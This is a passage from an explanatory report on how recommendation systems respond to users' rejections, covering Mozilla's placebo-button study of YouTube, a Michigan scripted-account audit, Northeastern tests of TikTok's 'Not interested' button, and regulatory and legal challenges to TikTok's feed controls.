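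The researchers therefore trained their model, CoNRec, to predict any rejection in the following seven days. This raised the coverage of the top category from 7% to 18%, and of the top four from 17% to 48%. Adding products that tend to be unpopular with the same people raised coverage to 25% and 64%. Part of the rise occurs because a week of rejections is more likely than a single rejection to include a given category. But the weekly target is also closer to the user's lasting dislikes.

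When CoNRec had to pick out the one product a user rejected from 20 the user had seen that day, it was correct 70% of the time, compared with 35% for the best earlier method. Predicting rejections without a shortlist is still much harder, and CoNRec's top 20 predictions included something the user rejected in the next week only 4.4% of the time. These results come from past records, and the researchers have not reported a live test.

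### How far one rejection should reach

Suppose a user hides a graphic video of a bombing, posted by a news channel. They may want to avoid that clip, that channel, violent footage or news in general. A model might describe each video by three numbers, each 1 or 0, for "news", "graphic" and "from this channel". The hidden clip has a 1 for all three. Its score is the sum of the user's weights for these features, and the most direct way to lower it is to reduce all three weights, say by 0.5 each.

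The softmax then multiplies a video's chance of selection, relative to an unrelated cooking video, by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, for every feature it shares with the clip. The last column shows what happens if the user next watches a calm report from the same channel and the model raises "news" and "from this channel" back up by 0.5.

| Video | After the hide | After also watching a calm report |
|---|---|---|
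| The hidden clip, or a copy of it | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Calm report, same channel | 0.37 | 1 |
| Graphic report, another channel | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Calm report, another channel | 0.61 | 1 |
| Cooking video | 1 | 1 |

One hide makes all news less likely, including calm reports from channels that the user has never rejected. When the user later watches a calm report, the model gets evidence that the violence was the problem, although the viewing also makes graphic reports more likely than they were just after the hide. The user can supply this evidence only if calm reports still appear. If the model had removed news altogether, it would have had no evidence with which to correct the mistake. Real models use hundreds of numbers without such neat meanings, but a single rejection still fits several explanations.

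How broadly a rejection applies depends partly on how engineers design the system. In 2013, Stern reported in *Facebook to Let You Say Why You Hide News Feed Posts* that hiding a Facebook post reduced what the user saw from the person or page behind it. Under that rule, the user in the example would see less of the channel. Yi and colleagues sort videos into a three-level hierarchy and apply their penalty only at the broadest level, since a penalty on the finer levels would add noise. If news were one of those broad groups, ignoring one news clip would count slightly against all news.

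The Google simulation counts any drop in similar recommendations as responsiveness, so its score doesn't distinguish a well-aimed response from an excessive one. A model that cut calm news by 60% for someone who objected only to violent news would score the same as one that cut the violent news by 60%.

During training, CoNRec is rewarded for predicting products similar to those the user later rejects. As a partial safeguard, the reward is reduced if the predictions also resemble products the user later likes. In the proposed use, Taobao would remove any product too similar to the predicted rejections, even though those predictions are guesses.

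Another approach is to infer why the user rejected something. Chen and colleagues at Tencent describe a woman who liked videos about food and animals but found one of people barbecuing rabbits cruel. A model that matched topics would have recommended the video to her, and one that treated her complaint as a rejection of the topic might have stopped showing her food videos. The researchers collected about 1,000 dislikes with the users' stated reasons and trained a model to sort them into types, such as dull content, offensive values and disturbing images. It chose the right type 65% of the time. For quick skips, where users gave no reason, a related model was right 54% of the time.

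When the researchers used their system to filter recommendations for selected Tencent News users, the dislike rate fell from 0.61% to 0.35%, but they don't say how many users took part. The system's reasoning can also be weak. In the rabbit case, its explanation drew on the user's interest in animals but also mentioned that she was a 36-year-old woman.

*Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) proposes storing the aversion itself, such as "no jump scares", as a link between the user and one aspect of an item. A language model would then judge whether each aversion is an absolute limit or only a preference.

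## Two tests of YouTube's buttons that gave different answers

In 2022, two teams outside the company tested YouTube's rejection controls, and their results differed most for the "Not interested" button. In an experiment with volunteers by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the button prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, the fewest of the four controls tested. Liu and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, used scripted accounts and found that the same button removed 88% of an unwanted topic from the homepage, and nothing else they tried did better. The results are compatible because Mozilla's volunteers rejected a few videos each and otherwise used YouTube as usual, while the scripts pressed the button repeatedly and watched nothing in between.

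### A placebo button

Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, a report for Mozilla, gave some people a button that did nothing, to find out what feeds would have shown without a rejection. Volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations and video player. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history, depending on the group. In the placebo group, it sent nothing. The sixth group saw no extra button, which let the researchers measure how often people give feedback without the added button.

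According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension recorded 568 million recommendations to 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022. The test of the buttons was much smaller, because only 6,147 people rejected any videos. They rejected 30,314 in total, or about five each. That still left around 1,200 people for each version of the button.

The researchers paired every rejected video with each video that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and counted the pair as a bad recommendation if the two were too similar. Mozilla noted that two videos about different games may seem alike to someone with no interest in games but clearly different to a fan. It therefore wrote a policy describing kinds of similarity, such as the same subject or the same political opinion, and 24 graduate students at the University of Exeter applied it to 44,434 pairs. In one bad recommendation,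 a person rejected a Fox News clip of Tucker Carlson on Justin Trudeau and later got one of Carlson on transgender people. In another, a person rejected live webcams from wartime Ukraine and later got a video about dead Russian soldiers.

The students could judge only a small part of the 163 million available pairs, so the researchers trained a model on their judgments. The model compared the titles, descriptions and transcripts of two videos and checked whether they came from the same channel. It could estimate how common bad recommendations were overall, but it was not accurate enough to detect subtle differences between the groups. The comparison of the buttons is therefore based on the pairs the students judged.

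### What the volunteers' rejections prevented

The last column below gives the main figures from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*. The middle column comes from Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022), which calls the placebo figure a share of participants, though it is a share of video pairs.

| What the button sent | Bad recommendations among judged pairs | Share prevented |
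|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Removal from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The share prevented is the decrease relative to the placebo group. For the channel button, this is (39 − 22) ÷ 39, or 43% allowing for rounding.

The 39% is far higher than the rate an ordinary user would see, because it comes from "high-risk" pairs, which an early version of the model helped select. Across all pairs, Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the placebo group's rate at about 2.3%, which means about 23 of every thousand recommendations would resemble a given rejected video.

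Mozilla argues that comparisons between the groups are still valid. This is probably true for ranking the buttons, but the percentages may understate how well they worked. Selecting high-risk pairs raises the number of similar pairs relative to dissimilar ones. The placebo group had 39 similar pairs for every 61 dissimilar ones, a ratio of 0.64, and the channel group had 22 for every 78, a ratio of 0.28. If the selection inflated both ratios by the same factor, dividing one by the other cancels that factor and gives a reduction of 56%. The same calculation gives 39% for removal from history and 16% for dislike and "Not interested". So the channel button may have prevented more than half of the bad recommendations in people's actual feeds, although Mozilla states that no control did. At that rate, the person with 23 similar videos would still have seen about ten.

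The extension also mixed dislikes into the groups testing stronger controls, because it sent a dislike whenever it could not send the message assigned to a group, as Mozilla told people installing it. This probably happened often in the history group, since a recommended video that someone has never opened is not in their history and can't be removed from it. YouTube offered "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" only in the menu on a recommendation, so rejecting a video from the player may have sent a dislike in those groups too. Because dislikes prevented so little, any such substitution would have made removal from history and the channel button look less effective than they were.

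The instruction "Don't recommend channel" is specific enough to check whether YouTube follows it. About 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the group whose button blocked the channel. The block therefore stopped roughly three quarters of these recommendations, but some still appeared, even in the first week. Mozilla acknowledges that some people may have found the channel again through search and watched it, but doubts that this explains every case. The substituted dislikes could explain some of the others.

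The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for reporting bad recommendations, so they were not typical users. Random assignment put the same sort of volunteer in every group, which protects the comparison between the buttons, but it can't make the volunteers representative. Mozilla's own interests are a separate concern. It published the results alongside a petition asking YouTube for better controls, and Tubefilter adds that Mozilla's Firefox competes with Google's Chrome.

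### YouTube's reply

YouTube's spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, objected to Mozilla's measure. In Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, she said that viewers can block a video or a channel, but that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because filtering them out could create echo chambers. Mezha.Media reports her explanation that "Not interested" removes a particular video and "Don't recommend channel" a particular channel. By that standard, most of what Mozilla counted as bad recommendations were not failures, because a viewer who rejects one horror compilation has asked YouTube to remove only that video.

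The objection has some merit, and Mozilla partly concedes it, admitting that one rejection need not suppress a topic forever. But YouTube's help page says that the feedback may tune a person's recommendations, which suggests that "Not interested" should do more than remove one video. The reply also doesn't address the videos people kept getting from channels they had blocked, for which it doesn't matter how similar the videos were.

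Hernandez also said that the report ignored how YouTube's systems work. Gizmodo's *YouTube’s Algorithm Reportedly Doesn’t Care if You ‘Thumbs Down’ Videos* pointed out that Mozilla had itself complained that Google gives researchers too little access to find out how they work.

### Forty videos, then forty rejections

Liu and colleagues knew of Mozilla's experiment and wanted a more controlled one. Mozilla's volunteers could reject videos on any subject, keep watching similar ones, and use YouTube's own buttons as well as the extension's. In August 2022 the Michigan team therefore ran a sock puppet audit, a test in which scripts control everything the accounts do.

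Of the 140 accounts, 139 completed the run. Each first watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, from channels on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), the American political left and the American political right. It then carried out one strategy 40 times. Some accounts went back through the videos they had watched, either disliking them one at a time or deleting the most recent one from their history. Others loaded the homepage and, on the first video from a list of channels on the topic, pressed "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or opened the video and disliked it. If the homepage showed no such video, they refreshed the page, so a strategy that worked quickly needed fewer than 40 presses. A sixth strategy was to watch politically neutral news. The control accounts only refreshed the homepage.

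The researchers used five accounts to test each strategy on each topic. They drew up five lists of videos per topic and gave each list to one account in every strategy, so that every strategy was tested against the same viewing histories. All accounts on a topic ran at the same time, from the same region but with different internet addresses. The researchers recorded the top ten homepage recommendations before the viewing, after it and after the rejections, and classified the recommended channels by hand.

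Watching 40 videos raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2% to 20% for the alt-right and from 11% to 37% for antitheism, with the two political topics in between. The topic never took up more than half of the page. The next table shows the average share across the four topics before and after the rejections. "Average change" is the mean of the four topics' percentage changes, so it can differ slightly from the change between the two averages.

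| Strategy, repeated 40 times | Share before | Share after | Average change | Topics with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 28.5% | 3.5% | −88% | 4 of 4 |
| Delete from history | 26.5% | 7% | −77% | 3 of 4 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 34.5% | 18% | −49% | 4 of 4 |
| Dislike watched videos | 26.5% | 14.5% | −45% | 2 of 4 |
| Watch neutral news | 26% | 16% | −38% | 2 of 4 |
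| Dislike recommended videos | 30% | 20% | −30% | 2 of 4 |
| Refresh only | 26% | 34% | +32% | 0 of 4 |

The channel button only stopped recommendations from the rejected channels, so it ranked below "Not interested". The researchers split the remaining recommendations on each topic by whether the script had rejected the channel they came from.

| Topic | "Not interested": rejected channels | "Not interested": other channels | "Don't recommend channel": rejected channels | "Don't recommend channel": other channels |
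|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-right | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Antitheism | 0% | 4% | 2% | 22% |
| Political left | 0% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| Political right | 0% | 6% | 0% | 24% |

After 40 rounds of blocking, the rejected channels had almost disappeared, but other channels on the same topic filled 16% to 24% of the homepage. "Not interested" removed the rejected channels just as well, along with most of the others. (This breakdown differs slightly from the paper's main results, which give 10% rather than 16% for the alt-right after channel blocking, but the pattern is the same.) In August 2022, pressing "Not interested" enough times made YouTube recommend less of a whole topic, including channels the account had never rejected, which is hard to reconcile with Hernandez's description of the button as removing one particular video.

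No strategy had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Videos from the political left made up 44% of these recommendations both before and after the scripts pressed "Not interested". For a fair comparison, each script loaded the same video on its topic every time, and that video may have determined most of the recommendations beside it. Liu and colleagues point to an earlier audit by Tomlein and colleagues, in which watching debunking videos did reduce conspiracy theories in this position. That audit took its first measurement beside a video promoting the theory and its later one beside a video debunking it. For Mozilla's volunteers, who watched whatever they liked, every control was also slightly less effective in the sidebar than on the homepage. Mozilla suggests that YouTube needs less feedback when it already has information about what someone is watching.

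The Michigan test is a demanding test of the sidebar because it checks recommendations beside a left-wing video. Rejecting left-wing politics didn't remove it from the sidebar there, and many users wouldn't expect it to. The test doesn't show what would appear beside an unrelated video, such as one about cooking.

### Why the order reversed

The most likely reason for the different answers is the number of presses. A channel block presumably works like a mute on X, so the first press has the full effect and a second press on the same channel adds nothing. A press of "Not interested" is evidence about the user's taste, and a single press is weak evidence against years of viewing. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each over several months, on any subjects they chose. The scripts rejected up to 40 videos on a single topic within hours, on accounts whose only remaining history was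 the 40 videos the scripts had just watched. If the evidence accumulates, the channel button should work better after one press and "Not interested" should work better after many. This would explain the two studies' results, but neither study varied the number of presses, so nobody has tested it.

The two tests differed even more in what deleting from the watch history did. A script that watches 40 videos and then deletes the most recent one 40 times has erased everything it watched, which is close to starting a new account. In Mozilla's experiment, each removal took one video out of a history that could contain thousands. One volunteer removed *A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week* in December 2021. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended that video again, along with dozens of medical stories with the same style of title, such as ones about a dad who drank a snow globe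 and a man licked by his dog.

Few people would press the button as often as the scripts did. Most of the Kuaishou users in the study by De Toni and colleagues rejected no more than one video per thousand. At that rate, 40 rejections would take 40,000 videos, which is more than five months of viewing for the average person in that group, and the rejections would be spread over everything the person disliked. Kaplan and colleagues similarly warn that real TikTok users may be less persistent than their scripted accounts and interested in more than one topic. Mozilla's 11% (16% after the correction for selected pairs) is the better guide for someone who presses "Not interested" once and forgets about it. Someone determined to clear a topic from the homepage has more reason to go by the 88%.

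The choice of outcome may also explain some of the reversal, but not all of it. Two videos from one channel tend to be alike, so a count of similar pairs should favour a button that removes channels, while a count of everything on a broad topic should not. In Mozilla's placebo group, however, 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected channel and 2.3% were bad. Even if every video from that channel was similar to the rejected one, such videos made up only about a sixth of the bad recommendations, too few to account for the 43% fall. Mozilla also found the channel button the most effective when it counted only pairs from different channels. Perhaps people who saw less of a channel also clicked less on videos like it, or perhaps YouTube treated the block as a sign of wider dislike. The scripts clicked on nothing, so they could have shown only the second effect.

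A volunteer who rejected one video about the war in Ukraine and then watched three others gave YouTube good reason to recommend a fifth, a possibility Mozilla acknowledges. Because the groups were random, such viewing should have been about equally common in all of them at the start, so it can't easily explain why one button beat another. It would make every button look weaker than it did on accounts where the viewing had stopped. The volunteers' use of YouTube's own controls had a similar effect, because people in the placebo group could still send real rejections and so improve the baseline feed.

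A script had to open recommended videos before it could dislike them. On the political right, the topic's share then rose from 26% to 34%. The rise may have been chance, or YouTube may have counted some of those visits as interest.

With only five accounts, chance could noticeably affect the results. Each account had ten recommendations, so one video out of the 50 changes the share by two percentage points. In an exact one-sided version of the researchers' statistical test, a result from five accounts can be significant only if the share falls in all five. After the accounts watched neutral news, the share of antitheist recommendations beside a playing video fell from 28% to 6%, and even that drop was not significant. The lack of significant effects in the sidebar therefore doesn't show that the controls have no effect there.

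The researchers compared each strategy with its own starting point, not with the other strategies. The gap between "Not interested" and deleting from history is therefore uncertain, particularly as deletion did better on the political left, where it removed the topic entirely and 10% remained after "Not interested". The evidence that "Not interested" works better than the channel button is more convincing, because it left less of the topic in all four cases.

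### What to decide before running a test

The two teams might have reported different results for the same buttons if they had swapped outcome measures, so researchers should choose a measure before collecting data, based on what the user wanted. If someone is annoyed by one presenter, the right measure is how often that presenter returns, and a 49% fall across the whole topic could be an unwelcome side effect. But blocking a channel fails someone who wants to stop seeing war footage if other war channels take its place. Neither team asked users what they had meant by a rejection and scored the feed against their answers. Both teams also left out whether wanted videos disappeared along with the unwanted ones, as did Google's simulation of dislikes.

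Without a comparison group, a test can overstate or understate a button's effect. Mozilla found that bad recommendations became less common as time passed after a rejection, perhaps partly because popular videos change and YouTube lets old interests fade. Each button's advantage over the placebo did not change significantly, whether the recommendation came within a week, within four weeks or later. Comparing each volunteer's feed only before and after a press would therefore have attributed the general decline to the button. In the test that used scripts, the topic's share rose on accounts that only refreshed, so the falls on the other accounts probably understate the strategies' effects. The size of that rise is uncertain because the comparison group had only five accounts per topic.

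Dose, the number of times a button is pressed, is the easiest of these to fix. The Michigan scripts reloaded the homepage after each press but recorded it only at the end. Recording it every time would have shown how many presses of "Not interested" it took to clear a topic. A field experiment could similarly compare the effects of people's first and fifth rejections of a subject, although people who reject something five times may dislike it more, or keep watching it.

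Test results can depend as much on how often researchers check the recommendations as on how often the user acts. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) used scripted accounts on YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, where parents worry that the site draws their children towards Russian. One kind of account watched ten children's videos in Kyrgyz and then browsed for eight steps. At the first step, YouTube recommended more videos in Kyrgyz than in any other language, but by the eighth it recommended more in English. Checking only the first step would have suggested that watching Kyrgyz videos had worked. Recommendations of Kyrgyz videos were steadier when an adult who watched in Kyrgyz had used the same device first. The study had at least 29 runs of each kind of account, compared with five in Michigan, but it tested viewing, search terms and shared devices, not the rejection buttons.

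A test also has to specify which part of the interface it measures, since a control that removes unwanted recommendations from the homepage may leave them in the sidebar. The position of the button also affects how much feedback the system receives. Rejecting a recommendation took at least two clicks with YouTube's own controls and one with the extension's button. Volunteers with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per thousand videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. A few very active people made that difference too noisy to be statistically significant, but among volunteers who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, a significant difference. The button didn't reduce how much people watched.

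YouTube has since been changing the controls that both teams tested. Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025) reported that the company was trying out a single thumbs-down button for its short videos, which combined "Dislike" with "Not interested" and sat behind the three-dot menu. The two original buttons had very different effects on the homepage in the Michigan test, and a user pressing the combined button could not choose between them.

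## How long a correction lasts on TikTok

The Michigan team last recorded YouTube's homepage when its scripts had finished rejecting videos, so the test couldn't show what happens when an account returns to the topic. People do return, sometimes on purpose and sometimes in a weak moment. Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University in Boston tested this on TikTok in March and April 2025. Their accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos, and then some began watching it again. TikTok brought the topic back in 11 of 15 runs when the account had only skipped its videos, and in 5 of 15 when the account had pressed "Not interested".

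### One viewing history, many accounts

The team chose cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. Cooking is common on TikTok and mostly harmless. Fitness videos can worsen worries about body image, and sports betting can become an addiction. TikTok's guidelines restrict some content on both of these topics. For each topic, a script running the phone app searched for the topic, watched the first 25 results and then scrolled through 200 videos in the "For You" feed. It watched every video on the topic to the end and skipped the rest within two seconds. A language model classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and other attached text.

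Of the 200 videos, 89 (44.5%) were about cooking, compared with 17 (8.5%) of those shown to an untrained account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5% and fitness reached 38%, while each made up 1.5% of the untrained account's feed. The true figures for cooking are probably somewhat higher, because the language model missed about a fifth of the cooking videos that human raters recognised.

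The researchers then copied the trained account's viewing history to new accounts, so they could test different treatments on accounts with the same past. Google's researchers had done this with simulated users, but the Northeastern accounts received recommendations from TikTok itself.

To check that the copying worked, the team trained a separate account on cooking, copied it four times and collected the next 200 recommendations for each account without reacting to any of them. The copies were shown about as much cooking content as the original, and far more than three new accounts were. The copies' feeds were not identical, because TikTok's recommendations are partly random.

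The method copied only what the account had watched in the feed, leaving out the 25 search results. Kaplan and colleagues also trained one account per topic, so all five runs on cooking began from the same 200 videos. The runs show how much TikTok's response to one history varies. Results might have varied more across five people who watched cooking videos but had different viewing histories.

### Pressing compared with skipping

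In a first test, the researchers used six copies of a cooking account. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped everything, and two pressed "Not interested" on each cooking video. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The 4.75% share did not differ significantly from the share on untrained accounts.

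In the accounts that kept watching, the share of cooking videos fell from 44.5% in the training phase to 30.5%, perhaps because the copies lacked the search results. The button's effect should therefore be measured against 30.5%, which gives a reduction of 84%.

That fall happened even though the scripts played each cooking video before rejecting it, which gave TikTok a sign of interest and a rejection for the same video. The rejection outweighed the sign of interest. A user who presses the button straight away might get an even stronger response, but the experiment didn't test this.

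The comparison may understate how well skipping works. The accounts in that group skipped every video, so their behaviour didn't single out cooking. Someone who skips recipes and watches football gives the system a contrast to learn from. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation in its test of the TikTok app. A script liked videos on a chosen topic until the feed filled with them, which took 100 videos or more, and then skipped the next 50. Liking had raised pet videos to three times their level on an account that only scrolled, and sports videos to twice, and neither fell during the skipping. TikTok had served twice as many sad videos about mental health as on the comparison account when the liking stopped, and three times as many by the end of the skipping. These are single runs, and 50 videos is a short test.

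Kaplan and colleagues then did five full runs for each topic. In ten of the fifteen runs, pressing the button left significantly less of the topic in the feed than skipping did. In the other five they found no significant difference, sometimes because skipping had also cut the topic sharply. A user can't know beforehand whether pressing the button will work better than skipping.

### What counted as a relapse

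Each run had four copies of the trained account. For 200 videos, two of them skipped and two pressed "Not interested". For the next 200, one account in each pair carried on as before, while the other started watching the topic again. The researchers counted a relapse if the account that had switched then got significantly more videos on the topic than its partner, using a two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/200 + 1/200)]

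Here p₁ is the topic's share on the account that switched, p₂ its share on the partner, and p its share on the two together. At the 99% level the researchers chose, z has to exceed about 2.58. Suppose the partner, which keeps pressing, sees 10 cooking videos in 200. The account that switched then has to see at least 25 in 200 for the run to count as a relapse, because 24 gives a z of only 2.51.

| Topic | Pressing beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after pressing |
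|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

These counts don't show how large a relapse was. An account with 25 cooking videos in 200 has relapsed by this definition, although 12.5% is far below 44.5%. Kaplan and colleagues write that many feeds became "dominated" by the topic again, but a count of significant differences can't establish that. The test can also miss a rejection that never worked, because it finds no relapse if both partners still see plenty of betting.

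The formula treats the 200 videos as independent draws, which they aren't, since one cooking video watched early may bring several more. Two accounts that behave identically could therefore drift apart more often than the 1% the test allows for. During each run's first 200 videos, two accounts skipped throughout and two pressed throughout, so comparing the accounts within each pair would show how often chance alone produces a gap this large.

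Fewer accounts relapsed after pressing the button (5) than after skipping (11). If relapse were equally likely after either action, a gap at least this wide would occur about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, ignoring the pairing within runs). The button's advantage is therefore likely but not certain. With five runs per topic, the differences between topics could easily be due to chance.

The advantage may come from scarcity. After a 200-video rejection phase, few videos on the topic are left in the feed, and an account can't watch what TikTok doesn't show it. The researchers kept the phase to 200 videos partly so that some of the topic would remain for the next one. If the scripts had pressed the button for longer, there might have been fewer relapses because there was nothing to relapse on. If scarcity is the cause, the button protects people by keeping the videos out of their feeds,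 and the earlier presses may offer little further protection once a few get through. Scarcity could also explain why betting came back least often, but fitness was just as rare on the untrained account and came back almost as often as cooking.

### A changed mind or a lapse

Kaplan and colleagues use "relapse", a term from addiction, for a return to an interest that the user had tried to curb. The term fits a man who is trying to stop betting and one evening watches a video of somebody's winning ticket, but not a woman who hid recipes while she was fasting and now wants ideas for dinner.

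She would want TikTok to bring the recipes back quickly. She would worry about the ten runs in which an account that had pressed the button watched every video it was offered on the topic and still got no significant increase in such videos. Making every rejection permanent would also keep the topic from people who had pressed the button by accident or because one bad video annoyed them.

The man made a considered choice not to see betting videos, pressed the button 200 times, and would want that choice to last even if he briefly watched some on a bad evening. If his feed then fills up with betting again, TikTok has given that brief attention more weight than his decision. He may also find it hard to start pressing again, since the videos now arrive when he is least able to resist them.

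TikTok's records of the two users could look exactly the same if it had only viewing time to go on, though the amount of viewing might help tell them apart. In a stretch of 200 videos, the scripts watched every one on the topic, which is closer to a changed mind than to a slip. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the man with the winning ticket. To test his case, the researchers would need an account that watched one or two betting videos after the rejections and then went back to rejecting them, so they could see whether the feed recovered.

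A platform could also keep a rejected topic out of the feed until the user searches for it or lifts the rejection, much as a mute lasts until the user ends it. The woman would have to take a few seconds to type "pasta", but the man wouldn't have to notice the problem and fight it a second time. That seems worth the inconvenience, at least for betting.

In November 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission considers that "Not interested" may not be enough to change a feed, because TikTok gives more weight to viewing time than to what users expressly choose. The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and disable viewing time as a signal. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates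 TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* reported that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control.

The Northeastern results support the Commission only in part. When a script watched a video and then rejected it, the rejection had more effect than the viewing. In a third of the runs, however, later viewing outweighed earlier rejections. Disabling viewing time as a signal would probably prevent this, since the accounts brought topics back only by watching videos, but the woman who wanted recipes would then need another way to tell TikTok that she wanted them.

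### Stopping without watching

Topics may start to reappear within minutes of a user's last press of the "Not interested" button, according to Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026). But after the accounts in the experiment stopped pressing the button, they watched every video on the topic that TikTok offered them. No account pressed it for 200 videos and then just skipped the topic, as users might if they thought the matter was settled. So the study doesn't show whether a rejection wears off by itself.

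The experiment also can't show whether a correction lasts longer than a day, because in every run the researchers made the rejections and returned to the topic on the same day. Twitter's old code specified how long a penalty lasted, but there is no such figure for TikTok.

The scripts were also more persistent than people, which makes the button look more effective than it would be for a real user, but they had no other interests, which makes it look less effective. During the rejections, a real user would probably come across something they liked, and watching it would help push the old topic out. After the switch, the accounts still skipped everything except the topic, so TikTok had no reason to show them anything else. A few cooking videos would count for less if the user also watched cats and the news.

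Kaplan and colleagues don't offer their percentages as a forecast for real users, and they say their results don't contradict people who say the button did nothing for them. In the Northeastern article, Levi Kaplan still advises using it because it generally works better than swiping past.

### A reset that runs out

TikTok also has a more drastic control called Algo Refresh, introduced in March 2023, which resets the whole feed. In a lawsuit that a court unsealed in October 2026, New York's attorney general alleges that the reset was only temporary. According to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*, the alleged limit was 200 videos, after which TikTok went back to using the person's earlier history.

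If the allegation is true, someone could reset the feed, avoid the old topic completely for 200 videos, and still see it return because of what they had watched months before. Each phase of the Northeastern experiment also happened to last 200 videos. Le and colleagues used TikTok's reset to give their accounts a fresh start, and an audit that does this would have to finish within 200 videos of the reset, or old viewing could affect the results.

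The lawsuit also alleges that TikTok gave some users a reset that appeared to work but left their recommendations unchanged. In three experiments in 2023, the company allegedly placed users in these placebo groups more than 63,000 times, counting anyone in two experiments twice, and compared their time on the app and the advertising revenue with those of users who got a working reset. According to The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment*, an employee objected in an internal chat that the feature was about "algorithm transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". TikTok says that it regularly tests new features, like most companies, and that the lawsuit mischaracterises how Algo Refresh works.

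Mozilla also used a placebo, but on people who had volunteered for research. The allegations matter for anyone judging a control from experience, because the reset could work for one user and be useless for another.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

An audit describes a platform at the time of the test, and TikTok changes often. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits to see whether their results still held. The main one, by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman, was more than three years old. Several of the findings had changed. Repeating the work took about nine person-months.

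| | Earlier audits | January–February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest influence on the feed | Following an account | Watching videos |
| Similarity between the feeds of accounts that behave identically | 35% | About 10% |
| Watching more than three quarters of a video | Little extra effect | Strong extra effect after four times through |

Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts. The records listed the videos that the accounts had watched, but for most accounts they contained no likes or follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. Following may have had so little effect because the website never passed it on. Another possible explanation is that TikTok now gives watching more weight than it used to. Likes and follows made in the phone app did appear in the records, which is a good reason to run tests in the app,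 as Kaplan and colleagues did.

The earlier work had problems too. In some tests, accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the other videos. One team had published incomplete code, and the other team's code was no longer online. The measure of similarity also affected the results. When Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts in different countries by how many hashtags their videos shared, the feeds looked almost unrelated, but the similarity was around 65% when they counted two videos as similar if at least one hashtag matched, even partly.

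TikTok also banned five of the accounts during the study and another fifteen afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so fast that the researchers had to give up testing there. They repeated some of their tests after a short interval and reached the same conclusions, so the differences from the earlier audits are unlikely to be noise.

Mosnar and colleagues didn't test "Not interested", so their study isn't evidence that the button itself has changed. But the Northeastern figures were more than a year old when Kaplan and colleagues published them in May 2026, and TikTok may since have adjusted how much a rejection counts. Researchers could repeat the test using the copied histories to give new accounts the same viewing history as in 2025. Differences in what the accounts had watched then couldn't explain any change in the results. Researchers couldn't hold everything constant, because the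 supply of new videos changes and TikTok could block the copying.

Mosnar and colleagues argue that regulators need repeatable audits to verify that a platform has made the changes they demanded. If TikTok redesigns its feed for the Commission, the fifteen runs from 2025 would give regulators a baseline, provided someone can still repeat them.

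## Whether people know the controls and learn what they do

The researchers who tested YouTube and TikTok programmed their scripts to find each button and keep pressing it, whatever happened to the feed. People have to know that a button exists, and they may stop pressing it if it seems to do nothing. Liu and colleagues also ran a survey and estimated that 44% of American adults who use YouTube didn't know about "Not interested", the button that had worked best in their test.

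### Who knows the buttons and who presses them

The team recruited 300 American adults through Prolific, a site for paid research, and showed them screenshots of four buttons so nobody had to recognise a button by name. It kept the answers of the 274 people who passed three attention checks. The sample was younger than YouTube's audience, so the researchers weighted the answers by age and gender. The usage figures below cover only people who knew about the button and had been shown recommendations they didn't want. The ratings come from those who had used the button to get rid of such videos.

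| Button | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Average rating (1 = not at all effective, 5 = completely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.52 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.42 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.76 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.10 |

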